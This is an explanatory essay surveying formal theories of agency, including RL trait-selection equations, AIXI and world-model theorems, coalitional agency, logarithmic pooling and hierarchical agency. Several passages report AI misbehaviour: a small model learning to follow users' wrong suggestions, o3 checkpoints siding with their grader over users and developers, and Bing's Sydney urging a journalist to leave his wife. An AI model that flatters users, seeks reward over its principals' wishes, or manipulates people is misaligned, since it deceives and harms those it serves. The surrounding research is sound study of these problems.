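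Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from four organisations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Arguments about why traits spread are mostly qualitative at present, and the team wants to test them against measurements. They also hope to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause.

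Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how one can write such changes as an equation. Let s be the amount of a trait in a response, T its average over all the model's responses, and ω a response's new probability divided by its old one. One training step changes the average by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The last term is zero if a given response always has the same amount of the trait. For example, suppose 20% of a model's responses agree with whatever the user suggests, and a training step makes each of these 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.04, so the share of such responses rises to 24%.

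Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user suggests an answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model eventually followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. The changes the researchers calculated from the equation closely matched the ones they measured.

The Price equation holds for any change in a population, so by itself it doesn't predict what training will do. In these experiments, the researchers calculated ω by comparing the model before and after each step. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a related equation that does predict a behaviour's growth, using how common the behaviour already is and how much better than average it scores. With one constant fitted to a single run, the equation predicted the gains in reward across 318 training runs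 with a correlation of 0.79.

This work supplies part of the missing process, but it doesn't yet connect with the theorems. A perfect arithmetic student doesn't need the user's suggestions, so no theorem about what success requires would predict that the model learns to follow them. Conversely, success may require a trait that training can't spread because none of the model's responses show it. To connect the two, someone would have to prove that training leads to low regret on the relevant tests. The equations also mostly describe behaviour. Soubki and colleagues measured some internal features as well, but trained only the later layers of the network so that the meaning of those features wouldn't change.

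### Selecting for active inference or AIXI

Richens and colleagues regard their theorem as strong support for active inference and other theories that assume agents have world models. The theorem does support that assumption, but an agent that plans to maximise expected reward can use the same model. The theorem therefore doesn't favour active inference over other theories.

The two sets of world-model theorems also don't derive an agent that minimises expected free energy. They measure success at goals that somebody else chooses, and gaining information doesn't count as success in itself. In the example with the passage and the shelf, the information bonus sometimes made the mouse give up valuable crumbs for less valuable cheese. Selection for food would work against that bonus if better planners were available. A theorem in favour of active inference could instead limit the candidates to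 agents that don't plan to use what they will learn. Such agents did much better with the bonus in RockSample, so such a theorem seems possible.

If a process chooses the policy with the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, that policy will do as well as AIXI by that measure. This is a selection theorem for AIXI, but a nearly trivial one, because the measure already includes AIXI's prior. Real training doesn't test agents in every computable environment, and it can't produce an uncomputable agent. The world-model theorems don't help much, since they show that an agent has an accurate model of one environment, not a mixture of all computable ones. The founders of AIXI Labs expect powerful reinforcement learning agents to converge towards a version of AIXI, and proving that would give a much more informative selection theorem.

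Training might still select for one feature of AIXI, which is that it treats reward as the goal. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

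In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Even a model that does seek reward may have nothing like AIXI's prior or unlimited planning.

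## Proposals to combine theories or keep several

Richard Ngo says that active inference includes expected utility maximisation, but he doesn't think either is good enough as a theory of agents. In 2025 he proposed coalitional agency, in which an agent is a group of subagents that bargain with one another. Each subagent may itself be such a group.

Ngo objects that expected utility theory separates beliefs from goals, whereas real agents express both in the same concepts. A farmer who learns that "blight" is really two diseases has to revise both what she expects and what she wants to prevent. Active inference avoids this problem by treating goals as a kind of prediction. Ngo thinks it still needs a good account of how an agent's parts reach a decision when their goals conflict and each can act strategically.

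### Dividing the cakes

Suppose Alice and Bob each value cakes in proportion to how many they get, and want to merge into a single expected utility maximiser. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the merged agent should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. If there are 10 cakes, Alice gets a of them and her weight is w, that sum is

w × a + (1 − w) × (10 − a).

The merged agent gives everything to Alice if w = 0.51 and to Bob if w = 0.49. If w = 0.5, every division is worth 5, so the offer of one extra crumb could lead it to leave either of them with nothing. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for everything, but the loser would want to back out. They might prefer an agent that values fairness between them, but no weighted sum of their two utilities includes fairness. For similar reasons, Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom, which forbids an agent from preferring a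 coin toss to both of its possible results.

A commenter replied that the trouble comes from the unusual preferences, in which utility is proportional to the number of cakes. If each person's utility is instead the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights lead to five cakes each and an average utility of about 2.24, compared with 1.58 if one person gets all ten. If their utilities really are proportional, they shouldn't mind uneven divisions. Suppose the merged agent can bake 11 cakes a day for one of them or 10 for the other, and chance decides each morning whose cakes are easier to make. Baking only the easier kind gives each person an average of 5.5 cakes a day, while dividing the baking time equally gives each 5.25.

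Another commenter objected more generally that Alice and Bob should accept only a merger on the Pareto frontier, where neither can gain unless the other loses. If they can also randomise, every such merger maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. This is correct, but the weights may not determine the division. Five cakes each maximises the equally weighted sum, but so do other divisions, just as the bettor's coin toss was only one of the optimal choices under the least favourable prior. The commenter suggested that the merged agent could toss a coin when it starts running and then serve whoever wins. Ngo answered that, strictly speaking, Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum of utilities, not a lottery over several such sums.

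Ngo's main reply is about incentives and trust. A married couple who each make some of the decisions will sometimes act inconsistently, and so fall short of the frontier. They could reach it if one spouse made every decision and took the other's wishes into account, but the other would have to trust that spouse to keep doing so, and few people would. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for a similar reason. Ngo therefore considers only mergers that the existing agents can build without giving one of them all the power.

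A commenter proposed that two AIs could get round this by jointly supervising the construction of a successor, checking its source code and then giving it their resources. Ngo thinks this works only if the code contains an explicit utility function, which a neural network's doesn't. Even then, Alice could claim that she gets furious without cake, and might find it worthwhile to become someone who does. The commenter answered that an AI could work out the other's real goals from records of its training, but Ngo doubted that agents of equal intelligence could reliably do this. They therefore disagree about whether agents can verify each other's goals, and the theorem about the frontier assumes that they can.

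If agents with simple, explicit goals do merge more easily, others may feel pressure to simplify theirs to join a winning coalition. Ngo accepts that he is trying to prevent this. He points out that companies, which come fairly close to having one explicit goal, already merge more easily than countries.

### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo suggests that subagents could bet on what will happen in a prediction market, bid in auctions to control the agent's actions, and vote on its values. In the mouse that wants both food and safety, the safety subagent might bet that there is a cat in the pantry. If it wins the bet, it gains money and its forecasts count for more next time. The food subagent may still win the auction for the next move. The subagents would vote on how much a biscuit is worth compared with a safe night.

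Formal versions of the first two mechanisms already exist. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan mentions logical induction, in which simple traders bet against one another on mathematical statements. He also describes bounded rational inductive agents, which hold an auction at each decision. Each bidder proposes an action and estimates its reward, and the winner receives the reward its action brings. All bidders get a regular allowance, so that one with bad luck can eventually bid again. The reward in this auction comes from outside, whereas the subagents in Ngo's coalition would have to agree on it. Ngo presented his plan as a rough sketch, without a theorem about an agent that uses all three mechanisms.

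The main formal progress since then is by Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each subagent as a probability distribution P_i over outcomes and take log P_i as its utility, which is the exponential map from active inference in reverse. The merged agent is their logarithmic pool:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × P_n(o)^β_n / Z.

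The weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A subagent benefits from the merger if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

For example, suppose two subagents agree that cheddar is best but disagree about second place. Because their preferences mirror each other, both get the same expected utility from either merger:

| Distribution | Cheddar | Brie | Camembert | Expected utility for each subagent |
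|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent alone | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.36 |
| Second subagent alone | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| Plain average of the two | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.32 |

The logarithmic pool benefits both subagents because it makes their shared favourite more likely. Lee and colleagues prove that when there are at least three outcomes, some mergers of this kind benefit every subagent. A plain average can never benefit one subagent without harming another, and neither can the logarithmic pool when there are only two outcomes. For example, if one subagent gives cheddar a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9, the pool's probability is in between, so the second gets less cheddar than it would alone. For some sets of subagents, no choice of weights benefits them all.

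They also apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect" in language models, in which bringing out a benevolent persona also brings out its opposite. In their model, to a first approximation, eliciting the bad persona and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing the good one.

These theorems are exact, but they cover a special kind of agent. A lone subagent draws its outcome at random from its own distribution, even though choosing cheddar for certain would give it a utility of −0.11. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would take the cheddar and gain nothing from the merger. The pool also adds up weighted utilities, the method the cake example was meant to discredit, and its members cannot lie about their preferences. The theorems therefore also leave out the bargaining that Ngo thinks is missing from other theories.

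### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, thinks the theory of agents lacks an entire branch of mathematics. He uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Kulveit calls a system an agent if this gives a short and efficient description of it. A company can be an agent by that standard, and so can its departments and their employees. Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two companies. Kulveit wants an equally good theory for relations between levels, which he calls hierarchical agency.

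Kulveit gives a cult as an example of what is hard to express. The members approve of what they do, and their utility functions match the cult's, so there is no conflict under a theory that considers only utilities. But they seem to have lost some of their agency to the group. In a healthy family, by contrast, both the family and its members can become more capable. Kulveit would like a theory that could be used to define this difference, and eventually to say precisely what it means for a person to be kind to the conflicting parts of their own mind.

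In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit says that such a theory must treat the whole and its parts as the same type of mathematical object, so that the same theory applies another level up or down. The objects must represent goals and beliefs, and the theory must be rich enough to describe real situations, such as a company that wants its staff to be more loyal. Social choice theory fails the first condition because it starts with voters and ends with something like a contract. The objects in Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which divide a world into an agent and its environment, have no goals. In markets, the traders and the market influence each other, but Kulveit thinks buying and selling is too narrow a form of interaction, since real subagents can also make side deals or sabotage one another.

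He finds active inference more promising because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs and passes predictions both up and down the hierarchy. A company's wish for loyal staff, for example, might be a prediction about the level below it, which the company then acts to fulfil. He told Filan that this is a starting point and said, "I would not claim we are there yet."

Kulveit thinks alignment researchers need the theory because people give AI systems conflicting goals without saying how to resolve them. His example is Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft didn't want this, but the journalist got a famous story, and Microsoft had also asked the chatbot to be engaging. He argues that if the instructions conflict, almost any behaviour is aligned with some reading of them.

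### What the group has formalised

The main formal result from Kulveit's group concerns agents on the same level. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper that Kulveit co-wrote, defines agents that minimise a free energy, which measures how far the future they expect diverges from the one they prefer. It then defines an equilibrium for several such agents and relates it to existing concepts in game theory. The agents can differ in how rational they are and can have mistaken models of the world. This brings active inference and game theory closer together, but the equilibrium doesn't meet Kulveit's first requirement because it is a condition on the agents' strategies, not another agent.

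Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, found that a group of active inference agents doesn't necessarily minimise expected free energy as a whole, so the group may not be an active inference agent itself. Something similar can happen in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who each pursue their own points may both defect, while a single agent pursuing the pair's total points would cooperate.

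Lee and colleagues' proposal meets the first requirement, since a pool of distributions is itself a distribution and can join a larger pool. It is less clear that it meets the others. To express a company's wish for loyal staff, it would have to include the employees' future preferences among the outcomes.

A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* offered a toy model of when a group acts as one agent. In this model, one can ascribe intent to a decision if it is the unique best choice under some beliefs and some utility function. Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both toss. Each could intend this, for example if she wants to match the other player and believes he will mismatch any definite choice she makes. But the two can't jointly intend it, because whatever utilities a single agent gives to the four possible results, choosing the best one directly is at least as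 good as tossing two coins. If both choose heads, they can jointly intend it.

This test rules out some behaviour, unlike the claim that everything maximises some utility function. The reviewer calls the model extremely simplistic, and expects that a full version will need infra-Bayesianism and that a better theory of single agents will have to be developed first.

### Several theories for one ant colony

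Jonas Hallgren and his co-authors would rather study the differences between existing models of agents. *A Phylogeny of Agents* (2025) uses the example of a colony of harvester ants looking for food. Ants lay chemical trails that strengthen when they find food and fade when they don't, so the colony soon moves its workers to the best patches. An economist can treat the strength of a trail as a price that attracts labour. A biologist can treat the colony as a single organism trying to survive, and a cognitive scientist can treat the trails as its memory. Hallgren and his co-authors argue that each field developed its model to make the predictions it needed. They propose tracing the history of these models, as biologists trace the descent of species, to find out which share mathematical ancestors and might combine well.

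They consider this urgent for alignment because of systems such as a company run entirely by AIs. Such a company might obey the law and pursue its stated goals perfectly, yet contribute to a dangerous race with other companies and collapse at the first shock. Someone who used only one model could miss the danger. This is a good reason to check the company's legal compliance, goals, effect on competitors and fragility, but a single model of the company could include all four, so checking them doesn't require four kinds of agent.

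Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, compares what six fields include in their models:

| Field | Strategic reasoning needed? | Memory needed? | Theory of mind needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural economics | Yes, but limited | Yes | No |
| Evolutionary biology | No | No | Rarely included |
| Developmental biology | No | Yes | No |
| AI and robotics | Yes | Yes | No |
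| Control theory | No | Very little | Not applicable |
| Cognitive science | Yes | Yes | Yes, for social behaviour |

Here theory of mind means the ability to model what others believe and want. Hallgren warns on his website that his current drafts, which he wrote with the help of a language model, are "systematically overconfident". The draft containing the taxonomy uses "sufficient" in two incompatible ways. In the comparison it mostly means that a simple version of a feature is enough, but later it means that having the feature guarantees all the others. The draft also says that memory implies having goals, although a diary has memory but no goals.

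Its account of slime mould has a similar problem. This single-celled organism can find the shortest route through a maze to food. Hallgren represents the control theorist's view by an equation for the density ρ_i of the organism in each tube:

dρ_i/dt = α(ρ*_i − ρ_i) + β Σ_j (ρ_j − ρ_i).

The first term pulls the density towards a set point ρ*_i, and the second evens it out between neighbouring tubes. The draft says this predicts convergence on the best path. But with fixed set points, the equation leaves some of the organism in every connected tube, so it doesn't explain how slime mould abandons the longer routes.

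The comparison still raises the useful question of why the fields disagree. For memory, part of the answer is the difference between MDPs and POMDPs, since the fields that omit memory may study problems where an agent can see everything it needs. Hallgren similarly writes that apparent disagreements often reflect different environments. He hopes for a theory that builds complex abilities out of simpler ones, so his pluralism seems more like a research strategy than a belief that no general theory exists.

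### What would count against pluralism

A commenter on *a phylogeny of agents* objected that the ants in a colony behave the same way however an observer interprets them. The ants don't pay each other, so the "prices" exist only in an economist's interpretation. The commenter compared these prices to the clusters people see in a regular grid of dots, which come and go although the dots don't change. On this view, interpretations like the economist's can suggest good questions but are neither true nor false.

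The post's defender replied that seeing a cluster of dots doesn't help predict anything, while the economist's mathematics does predict how ants divide their work. The defender conceded that the approach would be pointless if combining the views produced no new way of modelling agents. Pluralists therefore need cases where the fields' models make different predictions and each is right under different conditions. For example, Hallgren's control theorist expects slime mould not to learn from one trial to the next, so improvement with practice would count against that model.

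The strongest evidence against pluralism would be a single model that predicts as well at every level as the specialists' models do. A researcher might fit a model to individual ants and then, without adjusting it, use it to predict how quickly a colony moves to a new patch and which colonies survive a drought. If it predicted these as well as the economist's and the biologist's models, those models would add nothing to it.

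Separate models might be worth keeping even if one model could cover everything they do, just as physicists don't track every molecule in a tank of gas to predict whether it will burst. Hallgren judges models by both accuracy and length, so the single model would also have to be short enough to use. Until someone builds one, a researcher who wants to predict where a colony of ants will go tomorrow has good reason to try several models and compare their forecasts with what the ants do.
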